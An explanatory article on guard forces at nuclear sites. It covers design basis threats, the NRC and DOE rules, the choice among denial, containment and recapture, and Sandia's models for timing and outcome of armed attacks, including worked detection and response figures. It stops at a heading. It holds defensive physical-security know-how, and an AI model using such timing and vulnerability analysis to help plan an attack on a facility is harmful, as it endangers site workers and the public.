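# Protective forces at high-value sites: sizing, arming, vetting and testing guards, from nuclear facilities to AI data centers

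## What a protective force is and the threat it is measured against

A protective force is the group of guards who must detect, stop and respond to attacks on a site where a successful attack would do grave harm. In the United States, the best-documented forces guard nuclear sites. Some protect the plants and laboratories that hold nuclear weapons or the material to make them, where the worst outcome is theft or detonation. Others protect commercial power reactors, where an attacker would try to release radioactive material by wrecking safety equipment, which regulators call radiological sabotage.

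No protective force can defeat every attack, so anyone who builds one has to decide how large an attack it should be able to defeat. Nobody can show that a force is too small until that threat has been specified. Regulators specify it by describing a reference attacker in a document called the design basis threat (DBT). Much of the debate about guards is about what that document says.

### Detection, delay and response

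Guards are one part of a system that has to notice attackers (detection), slow them down (delay), and get armed people into position to stop them (response). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) how four reactor sites had strengthened each part after the September 2001 attacks. The sites added cameras and random patrols on the outlying land to spot intruders before they reached the inner perimeter. They put fences outside the reactor buildings, blocked off entrances, and placed obstacles indoors, some permanent and some for officers to deploy once an attack began. They also built bullet-resistant positions with gun ports and raised the minimum number of officers on duty.

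All this protects a site only if officers are in position before the attackers finish. Suppose attackers set off a sensor at the fence and need five more minutes to reach the pumps they mean to destroy. An alarm operator takes one minute to confirm on camera that the alarm is real, and officers take another three to reach their firing positions, which leaves a minute to spare. Now suppose the fence sensor is dead, and the first alarm comes from the last door, when the attackers need only ninety more seconds. The response still takes four minutes, so the same officers, with the same weapons, arrive two and a half minutes late.

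A barrier that attackers cross before anyone detects them gives the guards no extra time to respond, and guards who arrive after the pumps are wrecked are too late to prevent the sabotage. Thieves have to carry the material out, which gives the force another chance to stop them (planners call this containment). Saboteurs who are ready to die don't need to escape, so the force may not get that chance. Officers who arrive in time must still win the fight.

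### Kinds of guard

The word "guard" covers people with different jobs. An unarmed watchman checks badges, watches screens and calls for help, which contributes to detection but little to response. An armed officer may have to look after a gate or search lane during an attack. An armed responder's only duty during an attack is to move to a position and fight. Tactical teams train to move and shoot as a unit and can assault attackers who hold a building, which is a different skill from defending a fixed position.

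These differences matter when interpreting a headcount. At the reactor sites GAO visited, the officers who searched vehicles at the entrances were the most exposed to attack. The sites therefore stationed others in protected "overwatch" positions, where they could watch the search, give covering fire and raise the vehicle barrier if the officers at the gate no longer could. A total headcount gives little idea of how many officers would be free to meet attackers elsewhere. Unarmed officers must meet standards too. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) rewrote its reactor security rules, it added a minimum age of 18 for unarmed officers and physical requirements that fit their duties.

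### Who writes the rules

The Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the nuclear weapons sites, sets requirements through numbered orders and binds its contractors to them by contract. Two orders dated August 30, 2021, together replaced an older one, 473.3A. Order 473.1A, *Physical Protection Program* (2021), covers barriers, locks, alarms and access control. Order 473.2A, *Protective Force Operations* (2021), written by Mark Hojnacke, covers the guards, whether federal employees or contractors. The DBT is in a separate order, 470.3. Order 473.1A requires planners to start from the adversary capabilities in the DBT and from their own assessments of risk and vulnerability. It also sorts assets into protection levels numbered 1 to 8, and only its attachment for levels 1 to 4 has a chapter on protective force posts.

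Companies own power reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, licenses and inspects them. Its security rules are in Part 73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 73.1 describes the DBT, section 73.55 covers the physical protection of reactors, and an appendix covers guard training. A company needs the NRC to approve its security plan before it can operate a plant. The plan describes the site's layout, gives the minimum number of officers defending the vital areas (which hold the equipment for safely shutting down the reactor), and explains how the force will counter each kind of attack in the DBT. The company hires the guards itself or pays a contractor to supply them.

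### What a design basis threat contains

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) design basis threats (DBTs) describe the attackers a site must defend against "with high assurance", according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. They have been in NRC regulations since 1979. The DBT for reactors covers the number of attackers, their training, weapons, equipment and tactics, the size of a vehicle bomb, an assault by water, and help from an insider, who may be passive (only passing on information) or active (taking part in the attack).

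Only the outline of the design basis threat (DBT) is public. The online federal regulations (eCFR) describe a "determined violent external assault", along with stealth and deception, but the detailed figures are in restricted documents, because an attacker who knew how many people and which weapons a site had prepared for would know what to exceed. GAO observed that this secrecy made it hard for the NRC to calm public worries about whether the DBT was realistic, since the agency could not show the public what it contained.

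The numbers come from both intelligence and judgment. In 1999, NRC staff began developing a method for screening threats. They first exclude capabilities that are already in the DBT or that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For the rest, they consider who has used the weapon or tactic, how often, in what sort of country, and against what sort of target. A method of attack common in a civil war abroad counts for less than one that has appeared in North America. To set the number of attackers for the 2003 revision, the staff looked at the size of terrorist cells worldwide and chose a figure within the range of most of them. They considered a larger group but rejected it because it would be more likely to be discovered before it attacked. They also judged that if several cells attacked together, as on September 11, they would not necessarily all target the same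 plant. Intelligence officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting this, but that there was little intelligence on threats to nuclear plants.

DOE and the NRC used similar intelligence but defined different attackers, partly because they protect different things. DOE sets its most demanding DBT for sites with nuclear weapons or weapons material, because its officials consider the consequences of a theft or detonation "orders of magnitude" worse than those of radiological sabotage. The NRC likewise sets a more demanding DBT for its licensees that hold weapons material than for reactors, and considers it invalid to compare a power plant with a weapons site. But at some DOE sites the danger is radiological sabotage, as it is at reactors. When GAO compared the two agencies' DBTs for radiological sabotage, it found that they had used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers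 and had analyzed vehicle bombs similarly, yet DOE's DBT included weapons and other capabilities that the NRC's did not. This difference is harder to explain, because the NRC had a long-standing commitment to comparable protection for comparable facilities.

### The enemy-of-the-state rule

Section 50.13 of the NRC's regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, exempts reactor license applicants from having to provide design features or other measures against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*). Section 52.10, *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007), gives the same exemption to applicants who use the newer licensing route.

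The rule dates from 1967, before any DBT existed, and NRC officials told GAO that the worry at the time was a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The thinking behind it is that a private company should not have to fight off what only a foreign military could mount. That seems fair as far as it goes, since companies have no air defenses and fighting wars is a government's job. (RAND, a research institute, puts the most capable states at the top of its five-level scale of AI security, so a data center built to that level would face the very attacker whom reactor owners may ignore.)

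The phrase "or other person" makes the rule hard to apply, because al Qaeda was plainly an enemy of the United States in the ordinary sense. The NRC did not use the rule to excuse plants from defending against terrorists, but similar reasoning reappeared in the argument that certain weapons were typical of an enemy state and so did not belong in the DBT. The commissioners asked their lawyers to explain what would make a characteristic of an attack an "enemy" one. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but it was not a paper for the commissioners to approve, and GAO found no agreed definition.

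### How the threat grew after 2001

The NRC had already revised its DBT once, adding a vehicle bomb after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. After September 2001 it issued a series of security orders. The order of April 29, 2003 increased the number of attackers, the range of weapons and equipment, and the size of the vehicle bomb. Plants had until October 29, 2004 to put new security plans into effect. The industry estimated that security improvements after September 2001 had cost more than $1.2 billion across all sites by the time GAO reported.

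When the NRC announced the 2003 order, it described the new DBT as the "largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should have to face under existing law. That phrase combines an intelligence judgment about how dangerous terrorists are with a policy judgment about how much a company should have to bear.

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress gave the NRC twelve factors to consider in a new rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2007) then turned the 2003 orders into a general regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service, plants now had to assume attackers who are willing to die and who may come in several teams from several directions, use boats, and time a vehicle bomb to coincide with an assault. The NRC left out attacks from the air, which it considered a matter for the military and other federal bodies. Critics objected that, after September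 11, a deliberate plane crash was one of the most plausible attacks. In January 2009 the NRC staff proposed giving the assumed attackers more capabilities, but the proposal failed on a 2–2 vote with one seat empty, according to news reports.

### The dispute over industry influence

GAO examined how the NRC developed the 2003 version. It called the process generally logical and well defined, but found that the staff sent a draft to the industry in January 2003 and kept revising their threat assessment while comments came in. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's association, objected to several items, partly on cost. NEI estimated that defending against one weapon would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year, and that the extra personnel to deal with an active, violent insider would cost $5 million per site per year. The table shows what happened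 to the main items.

| Item | Industry's position | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Smaller than in the draft | Cut to the size NEI proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Remove several | Removed a number, kept at least one that NEI opposed | Removed two more |
| Active insider | Remove | Kept | Kept, but a program for monitoring employees may count as reducing the likelihood |
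| Weight each attacker carries | No objection on record | A set maximum | Lowered |

The staff had reasons for what they dropped. For instance, terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft. NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis and from considering whether the defenses involved were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. That is possible, and the staff did resist NEI on the insider threat. But GAO also found that the underlying intelligence had not changed between the draft and the final version, so the case against the larger bomb was as good in January as it was in April. GAO concluded that the process had created the appearance of influence and raised the possibility of actual influence. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told a House subcommittee on national security that the report detailed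 "inappropriate influence", which GAO had not claimed to prove.

The commissioners' own cuts are at least as troubling. The staff had strong evidence for the two weapons the commissioners removed. One had been found in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other was easy to get and appeared in terrorists' training videos. The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for removing them. In the voting record, one commissioner called them representative of an enemy of the United States, while another accepted that the threat had grown but asked whether a private force could reasonably meet it. GAO recommended that an office other than the threat assessment section deal with industry, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what is unreasonable to ask of a private force.

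The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006), in its formal reply to Congress, accepted the separation of roles, which it had already carried out. It rejected the criteria, saying that detailed, prescriptive ones could unduly restrict the commissioners' authority. That doesn't fully answer GAO, which had already explained that it wanted general criteria, not detailed ones. Because the DBT's contents are secret, published criteria would have been about the only part of the decision that outsiders could check.

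### What a planner gets from it

Despite these disputes, a DBT lets a planner test the claim that a site has enough guards, which would otherwise be only an opinion. The planner can take the stated number of attackers, with the stated tools and inside help, trace each route to the target, and work out how long the attackers need and whether enough officers can get there first and win. Mock attackers held to the same limits can then try it at the real site, and if they reach the target, the claim was wrong. A DBT also lets planners estimate the cost of defending against a particular threat, as NEI did for a single weapon.

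In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many of the fixed requirements in its security rules with performance-based ones, which would make security depend more on how well the reference attacker matches a real one. It estimated the net saving at $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The NRC says that protection against credible threats would remain. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), replied that the aim was simply to save reactor owners money and that plants would become more vulnerable.

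A passing grade shows only that a force can handle the kind of attack described in the DBT. Plants design their security around the DBT, so their ability to withstand a real attack, as GAO put it, is essentially limited to how closely that attack resembles the DBT. When the commissioners removed two weapons from the list in 2003, forces that might have failed against those weapons no longer had to face them in a test, even though the guards were the same.

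## Deciding whether the force must deny, contain or recapture

The design basis threat sets the assumed strength of the attackers. A planner must still decide whether the force has to stop them at the vault door (denial), stop them at the gate as they leave (containment), or retake a building they have seized (recapture). A force that is good at one of these tasks may be badly placed for another.

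### Where each strategy fails

Denial means stopping attackers before they reach the asset or can act on it. Under DOE's *Manual for Protection and Control of Safeguards and Security Interests* (1994), denial fails when attackers gain "unauthorized control", so it can still succeed after they cross the fence or even break into the right building. Attackers have that control once they could cause a nuclear detonation or scatter radioactive material, credibly threaten to do either, or assemble a crude bomb on the spot from what they find there. Denial can therefore fail before anything explodes, because attackers who reach a warhead with explosives can already use the threat to bargain with the government.

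Containment means stopping attackers from leaving with the asset, even if they reach it and hold it for a while. It fails when the asset crosses the last line that officers actually cover, so the site has to decide in advance which line that is.

Recapture means retaking an asset or area that attackers already hold. It fails if the attackers achieve their goal before the force regains control. If thieves have already left with the asset, the force can only pursue them and try to recover it. The 1994 manual treated recapture, recovery and pursuit as responses for when denial or containment has failed, and called forces capable of rapid reaction "vital" to retaking anything.

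### How the asset decides

Recapture can work only if the force can mount an assault before attackers at the asset have time to do irreversible harm. Suppose a tactical team takes twenty minutes to gather, plan and break in. It can stop thieves who need forty minutes to cut open a safe and load a truck. But if attackers need only five minutes to finish a bomb, the team will arrive fifteen minutes too late, even if it is twice as large.

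Containment is enough only when the asset must leave the site to do harm. Stolen gold harms nobody but its owner while it is still on site, and police can pursue it afterwards. Copying complicates containment, because a thief can leave with a copy while the original stays in place. Some weapons material can do harm without leaving the site. *Testimony of Danielle Brian, POGO's Executive Director, on Inadequate Security* says that terrorists who obtained certain kinds could make an improvised nuclear device in minutes. That estimate comes from a campaigner, not a weapons laboratory, but DOE took the possibility seriously enough to include on-site assembly in its 1994 test for denial.

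Containment has no purpose against reactor saboteurs, who have done their part once they destroy enough of the equipment that cools the fuel.

### DOE's categories of nuclear material

DOE grades special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) by its quantity and by how little work it would take to make a weapon from it. The current thresholds are in DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order of August 2026 that replaced the two 2021 orders on barriers and guards. Letters from A to E rank how attractive the material is to a bomb maker, and Roman numerals give the resulting category. These are the top two categories:

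| Form of material | Plutonium or uranium-233, Category I | Plutonium or uranium-233, Category II | Uranium-235, Category I | Uranium-235, Category II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: assembled weapons and test devices | Any amount | None | Any amount | None |
| B: weapon parts, pure metal | 2 kg or more | 0.4 to 2 kg | 5 kg or more | 1 to 5 kg |
| C: oxides, strong solutions, fuel elements | 6 kg or more | 2 to 6 kg | 20 kg or more | 6 to 20 kg |
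| D: weak solutions, residues | None | 16 kg or more | None | 50 kg or more |
| E: highly irradiated or low-enriched material | None | None | None | None |

The category depends on the material's form as well as its weight. Five kilograms of uranium-235 as pure metal, which would roughly fill a coffee mug, is Category I, but the same amount as oxide is only Category III.

Planners must also consider whether attackers could gather several small lots into a large one, which DOE calls roll-up. The order gives conversion factors, under which a kilogram of uranium-235 in level C material counts as a quarter of a kilogram of metal. A building might hold 3 kg of uranium-235 as metal in one room and 10 kg as level C oxide in another. Each lot alone is Category II. If attackers could collect both, the effective quantity is 3 + 10/4 = 5.5 kg, which exceeds the 5 kg threshold for Category I. Under the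 2021 rules, a site could avoid the higher category by showing that its security measures made roll-up not credible, but it then had to keep those measures in place.

DOE's 1994 manual required guards to contain Category I and II material, meaning prevent anyone from removing it. They also had to deny access where access alone was an unacceptable risk, as with certain sabotage targets and "Category IA" material, which appears to mean Category I at level A, or whole weapons. The manual did not require either strategy for Categories III and IV. Category III material could be kept in a locked room with either an alarm or a patrol at least every eight hours. With patrols alone, a thief might have had a head start of nearly eight hours.

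The manual's wording left it unclear whether loose metal required denial. A separate set of DOE requirements for contractors called for denial where access created an unacceptable risk of theft of Category I material, and that would cover a store of pure metal. But a site that relied on the manual's example of whole weapons might have concluded that containment was enough, even though the manual defined unauthorized control to include building a bomb on the spot.

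The NRC uses a separate scale for the companies it licenses, so interpreting a category number requires knowing which agency assigned it. NRC's *Categories of special nuclear material* lists three categories, from high to low "strategic significance".

### DOE's move to denial

Early policy was mostly about theft. DOE's *Physical Protection of Special Nuclear Materials* (1979) described a system to deter, prevent and respond to theft, including by recovering the material. The rules included denial by 1994, but Brian testified that most sites where attackers might improvise a bomb still planned to contain them inside the building. DOE then told guards at such sites to deny access instead. Brian called this a very important step, "if DOE can actually implement it".

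The Department of Energy (DOE) kept changing its threat policy. In December 2002, fifteen months after the September 11 attacks, it issued a physical protection order that left each site to set out its own strategies and still relied on a threat policy from February 1999. DOE issued a new threat policy in May 2003, but GAO told Congress in 2004 that the deadline for meeting it, the end of fiscal year 2006, was probably not realistic for some sites. In *Nuclear Security*, also from 2004, GAO urged DOE to re-examine how it graded the threat at sites with improvised-device concerns. DOE issued another threat policy in October 2004.

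In November 2005, according to POGO (the Project On Government Oversight, Brian's organization), the Secretary of Energy cut by about a quarter the number of attackers that most sites had to defeat. The Pantex plant, which houses assembled warheads, and the office that transports weapons kept the higher standard. If POGO's account is right, the cut did apply to sites with a high risk of an improvised nuclear device, for which DOE had adopted denial.

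A denial strategy affects where officers fight from. The Department of Energy's 2021 order on physical protection required that permanent guard posts and interior fighting positions at its most sensitive facilities be able to stop high-power rifle fire, and it set a higher bullet-resistance rating for new exterior ones. Barriers had to channel attackers into "attrition areas", where officers could wear them down. Delay devices such as sticky foam and cold smoke were partly meant to reduce reliance on recapture. The site still had to plan for recapture, recovery or pursuit in case the defense failed.

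Weapons and staffing follow from the same requirement. Officers who must stop a team of attackers before it reaches the vault need to match the attackers' firepower from the first shots. In 2005, GAO described the force at five DOE sites as a "heavily armed paramilitary force" with automatic weapons. Officers with this task also have to be nearby at every hour, unless barriers can hold the attackers until officers arrive from farther away. A force that plans to contain thieves needs vehicles that can get around the perimeter quickly and follow a getaway car, whereas a force that plans to deny access needs them mainly to bring reinforcements across open ground under fire, which is a reason to armor the vehicles.

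The 2026 order does not require denial or containment for any category. Contractors write a local strategy into a site security plan, which a designated federal official approves. At the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons program, the design basis threat remains the baseline. Other parts of DOE work out the attackers' numbers and equipment site by site. An approved plan is enforceable like any DOE order, and the older requirements stay in existing contracts until someone formally changes them, so little may change at first. Over time, two sites with the same metal could end up with different strategies, and only their security plans would show the difference.

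### Three cases

The table applies the strategies to three targets. The times are illustrative, counted from the first alarm, and real ones depend on the barriers.

| Target and strategy | In the first minute | At ten minutes | At an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold vault: containment | Confirm the alarm, close the gates, cover the exits | Hold the thieves inside until police take over the cordon | Negotiate, or chase the vehicle if they got out |
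| Store of weapons-grade uranium: denial | Fire from prepared positions between the attackers and the vault | Have the attackers stopped, or assault the vault with whoever is on site | Count the material, search for accomplices, pursue anything missing |
| Reactor cooling system: denial | Cover the doors to the vital equipment | Keep at least one working means of cooling the fuel | Clear damaged areas so that repair crews can get in |

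At the gold vault, the guards gain little by rushing in. Gold is heavy, so thieves need a truck and time to load it if they want to steal much, and officers behind a closed gate can largely stop them. If the thieves do escape with some gold, the owner loses money, which insurance can cover. The guards mainly need good communications, control of the exits and the patience to avoid turning the robbery into a hostage siege.

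The uranium store poses the hardest problem about ten minutes into an attack. If the attackers have reached the metal by then, denial has failed, and the officers already on site must be able to mount an assault themselves. Surrounding the building and waiting for an outside specialist team, as in a bank siege, could give the attackers the time they need. Even after a successful defense, someone has to count the material, because the attack could have been cover for an insider taking a few hundred grams.

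A reactor has more than one way to cool its fuel, so officers can lose some equipment as long as they keep one complete set running. Losing every set is very bad, but it doesn't release radioactive material at once because the fuel takes time to overheat. Recapture is therefore still useful even though nothing has been stolen, because retaking the pump room lets engineers restore cooling. DOE's 1994 manual similarly allowed for failure at DOE sites by calling for programs to limit the consequences of sabotage as well as prevent it.

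### Objections to denial

Denial is expensive because each target needs its own defenders or barriers at all hours. POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* estimated that a larger, better-trained force and an improved defensive strategy would cost $90 million at a single storage site. Technology can replace some guards, and DOE's *Protection Program Operations* (2016) required sites that were upgrading their security to compare the lifetime costs of the two. POGO's *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) argued for the more radical step of holding less weapons-grade material, at fewer sites. Closing a store removes the whole cost of denial there, although moving the material costs money and requires guards on the road. Assuming fewer attackers, as DOE reportedly did in 2005, reduces the budgeted cost of denial but not the force needed to stop a real attack.

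Some people object to having automatic weapons and firing positions in a research laboratory, as denial can require, and more weapons in daily use mean more chances of an accident. Containment has some of these problems too, because the force must still outgun well-armed attackers, and it does so at the gate, nearer to the public. It is better to reserve denial for material that requires it. Under the 2021 order, chemical, biological and radiological sabotage targets below the top four protection levels had no denial or containment requirement. Their sites had to follow the order's rules on barriers and access, and to plan for emergencies.

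The danger to staff is harder to answer. Denial starts the shooting early, when workers may still be in the building, and barriers against attackers can also trap workers inside. The 2021 order required barriers to delay anyone moving material while still allowing emergency evacuation, with an alarm or some other control on every emergency exit. Those requirements are sensible, but attackers can also leave through an exit that opens for staff. Where attackers could detonate something, holding fire doesn't protect the staff, because the explosion would kill them first. At a gold vault, holding fire does protect them, so a guard who lets armed thieves walk out as far as a closed gate has probably made the right decision.

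## Working out how many armed officers a site needs

Once a planner knows the reference attacker and has chosen denial or containment, the number of officers becomes partly a matter of arithmetic. Much of the method comes from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Officers have to get into position before the attackers finish, which Sandia's analysts call interruption. Then they have to win the fight, which the analysts call neutralization. The two probabilities multiply:

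system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

Gordon and Wyss (2005) describe system effectiveness as the probability that the system can thwart an attack. The probability of neutralization assumes that the officers have already arrived. A force that arrives in time for only half of attacks, but wins every fight when it does, is therefore 50% effective, and hiring better marksmen would not raise that figure.

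### Timing the attack

The planner begins with one path to the target, lists everything the attackers must do along it, and estimates how long each task takes and how likely the guards are to notice it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a training exercise with an answer sheet, gives these figures for saboteurs who want to blow up plutonium inside a reactor building:

| Attackers' task | Seconds needed | Chance of detection | Seconds left afterwards |
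|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the outer wall | 10 | 0.01 | 310 |
| Run to the reactor's fence | 124 | 0.01 | 186 |
| Climb the fence | 10 | 0.01 | 176 |
| Run to the reactor building | 12 | 0.80 | 164 |
| Break through the vehicle doors | 60 | 0.80 | 104 |
| Run to an inner door | 14 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Break through the inner door | 45 | 0.95 | 45 |
| Find the plutonium and set explosives | 45 | 1.00 | 0 |

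The officers in the exercise need 146 seconds to respond. The last task in the table that leaves them enough time is the run to the reactor building, which leaves 164 seconds. Sandia calls this the critical detection point. An alarm at the vehicle doors leaves 104 seconds, so on average the officers arrive 42 seconds too late. The exercise assumes that sensors detect the attackers only at the end of each task, which gives the officers the least possible time.

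The wall, the long run and the fence take up 144 of the attack's 320 seconds, but the guards have only a 1% chance of noticing the attackers at each. Better sensors there would let the guards use those seconds to respond.

The 0.95 probability of detection at the inner door comes from two sensors, one that misses half of all intruders and another that misses one in ten. The probability that both miss an intruder is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. This calculation is correct only if the sensors fail independently, but a power failure or a dishonest technician could disable both.

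### Treating the race as two uncertain times

Comparing average times isn't enough, because attackers may be faster than average and officers slower. *EASI* (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption; Bennett, 1977) introduced a method that accounts for this variation and could be run on a programmable pocket calculator. A later version for personal computers, *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, defines the probability of interruption as the chance that the response force arrives before the attackers complete their task.

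For a site with a single sensor, the formula in *EASI Model*, an appendix to a textbook on physical protection, has three factors:

probability of interruption = chance of detection × chance that the alarm reaches the responders × chance that they then arrive in time

EASI calculates the chance that officers arrive in time by treating the attackers' remaining time and the officers' response time as random quantities, each with an average and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the times vary). The officers arrive in time if their response time is shorter than the attackers' remaining time.

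Suppose, for example, that attackers need an average of 480 seconds after detection, with a standard deviation of 100, and responders need an average of 300 seconds, with a standard deviation of 90. On average, the responders have 180 seconds to spare. If the two times vary independently, the standard deviation of that margin is the square root of 100² + 90², or about 135 seconds. The average margin is therefore 1.34 standard deviations above zero, and if the margin follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, it is positive about 91% of the time.

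Suppose the sensor detects attackers with probability 0.90 and the alarm gets through with probability 0.95. The probability of interruption is then 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.91, or about 0.78. If officers who arrive in time win four fights out of five, system effectiveness is 0.78 × 0.80, or about 0.62. More than a third of such attacks would therefore succeed, even though the officers usually have three minutes to spare and usually win.

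The next table changes one thing at a time and leaves everything else, including the standard deviations, as it was.

| Change | Interruption | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Add 120 seconds of delay after the sensor | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Raise detection from 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Raise neutralization from 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Two more minutes of delay raise the probability of interruption by only six percentage points because the responders were already arriving in time in most cases. However long the barriers hold attackers, that probability cannot exceed 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, since in the remaining cases nobody calls the officers. Cutting the response time by 120 seconds has the same effect as adding 120 seconds of delay, and is subject to the same limit.

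### Why delay can help more at a real site

Delay helps more when a site has several layers of sensors, as most high-value sites do. In Sandia's exercise, the probability of interruption is initially 0.54. The officers' average margin at the critical detection point is 18 seconds, but their response time has a standard deviation of 44 seconds, so even a timely alarm gives them little better than an even chance. Cutting the response time to 90 seconds raises the probability to 0.88, and also adding two minutes of delay around the plutonium raises it to 0.99.

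The new barrier helps so much because it is behind all the sensors. An alarm at the inner door used to leave guards 45 seconds to respond and now leaves 165, so the critical detection point moves inward and the calculation now includes a sensor with a 95% chance of detection. Adding the same two minutes of delay at the outer wall would have achieved almost nothing. Once the probability of interruption has reached 0.99, adding a vibration sensor to the fence makes no visible difference.

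The result also depends on the attackers' aim. If they want to steal fresh reactor fuel instead, the probability of interruption is 0.99 even with the original 146-second response. Their route then goes through a vault wall that takes more than three minutes to breach, and they need two more minutes to take the fuel and 140 seconds to leave the site. A planner who tested the force only against theft would conclude that it was nearly certain to arrive in time, although it would be late for almost half of the sabotage attempts.

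The figure of 0.99 may be too high. Sandia set the chance of communicating an alarm at 0.97, so the result can exceed that only if each new alarm counts as another chance to get the message through. That is reasonable if an operator mishears one call, but if the radio network is down, every later alarm fails too. *Between detection and neutralization*, a conference paper on these communication steps, warns that analysts often assume the steps don't matter.

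Task times are open to a similar objection. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson, also at Sandia, criticize the traditional practice of adding up task times with little regard to uncertainty, complexity, or the efficiency attackers lose as they work through one task after another. Tired attackers slow down, which favors the guards. But a factor that affects every task, such as attackers having better tools than the planner expected, widens the range of possible total times. In the sabotage exercise, the times for the four tasks after the critical detection point have standard deviations of 18, 4, 13 and 13 seconds. The total has a standard deviation of about 26 seconds if the times vary independently, but 48 seconds if they all rise or fall together.

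EASI analyzes only one path at a time, but attackers will look for the best one. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, a training program, searches a diagram of the site for the paths with the lowest probability of interruption. EASI also gives a single probability with no margin of error. The software in *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach* instead simulates the attack many times with randomly varied inputs and reports a range. The range shows how uncertain the estimate is, but it still depends on sensible inputs.

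### Estimating who wins the fight

The probability of neutralization is much harder to measure than the probability of interruption, because engineers can time a volunteer cutting through a door but cannot stage a real gunfight. Planners therefore estimate it using judgment, computer models and exercises.

Judgment is the cheapest method. *Vulnerability assessment*, a paper from DOE's Central Training Academy, tells a security manager to consider the facility and its surroundings, the guards and safeguards, how quickly reinforcements can come and what they can do, and the attackers' capabilities. It says the manager must then validate the assessment through simulated attacks. That is good advice, because two experienced officers could look at the same site and put the guards' chance of winning at 0.6 and 0.9. In the worked example above, those estimates would give system effectiveness of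 0.47 and 0.70.

Combat models make the assumptions explicit. Developers built the Brief Adversary Threat Loss Estimator (BATLE) for the NRC in 1980, according to *Neutralization and system effectiveness*. *The ASSESS Neutralization Analysis Module* (Paulus, Jordan and colleagues, 1989) demonstrated a version of it on an imaginary site. The analyst enters the distance between the two sides and each fighter's weapon, posture, role as attacker or defender, and exposure while firing and reloading. The program then estimates the guards' chance of winning.

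In one example, an imaginary site has fourteen officers on duty when six attackers come to steal nuclear material from a vault. Standing orders keep three officers at their posts, which leaves eleven to deploy around the perimeter. It takes 30 seconds to assess the alarm and another 60 to send out the order.

| Seconds after the alarm | Officers in position | Officers with a line of fire |
|---|---|---|
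| 90 | 4 | 3 |
| 150 | 6 | 4 |
| 270 | 11 | 7 |

If the officers open fire as soon as they can, three of them face the attackers alone, and in the model the officers have about a 5% chance of winning. The fight is probably over within 35 seconds, before any reinforcements arrive. The site has more than twice as many officers as attackers, but buildings block some officers' view, and the five-member response team needs three minutes to arrive. Moving that team closer might help more than hiring another five people to wait in the same place.

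Paulus and colleagues suggest rerunning the model with the officers holding fire until all eleven are in position, but they don't say whether this helps. Waiting suits containment better than denial, because officers defending a reactor's pumps may not have three minutes to spare.

It is hard to judge how far to trust such models. *Comparison of ASSESS neutralization module results with actual small force engagement outcomes* (1991) compared the model's predictions with real police and small military fights and found a "surprising correlation". This is encouraging because those fights are roughly the size a site has to plan for. But a planner has to assume how many attackers will come and what they will carry, which an analyst can find out when studying a past fight. Sandia also kept having to make the model more realistic. *Reinforcements, ammunition limits, and termination of neutralization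 engagements in ASSESS* (1991), for example, added limits on guards' ammunition.

Results for larger battles are less reassuring. The Dupuy Institute's *Validating A Combat Model (Part VI)* (2019) compared a different model with historical engagements between units of about battalion size. For the battle of Chaudun, the model predicted the wrong winner until the analysts rated the American troops 2.5 times as effective as their opponents, a figure the institute calls outrageously high. For Medeah Farm, it still predicted that the German defenders would win after a similar adjustment of 1.6, although the attackers won. A model's prediction may therefore depend on a number for fighting quality that nobody knows before the fight. These battles involved artillery and many more people, so they don't show that BATLE is wrong about ten guards.

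Sandia has also compared models. *Report on Project Action Sheet PP05 task 3* (2013), from a joint project with South Korea, set out the strengths and weaknesses of BATLE and a simpler spreadsheet, and demonstrated a full computer simulation. Two programs that produce the same result may still share an assumption, such as that every officer will fire. Paulus and colleagues made that assumption in their example, but noted that poorly trained or inexperienced officers might not fire.

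Mock attacks are the best evidence available because they use the real site and the real guards, but a site can hold only a few of them. If a force wins four exercises out of five, the obvious estimate of its chance of winning is 0.80. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.99. Planners can narrow the interval by adding results from smaller drills or from other sites, though they then have to assume that those fights were similar.

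Because these estimates are so uncertain, a planner should test whether the proposed force still works if the probability of neutralization is 0.6 rather than 0.8. If having one more officer in position when the shooting starts makes the plan much less sensitive to that probability, the officer is probably worth adding.

### The NRC's floor of ten

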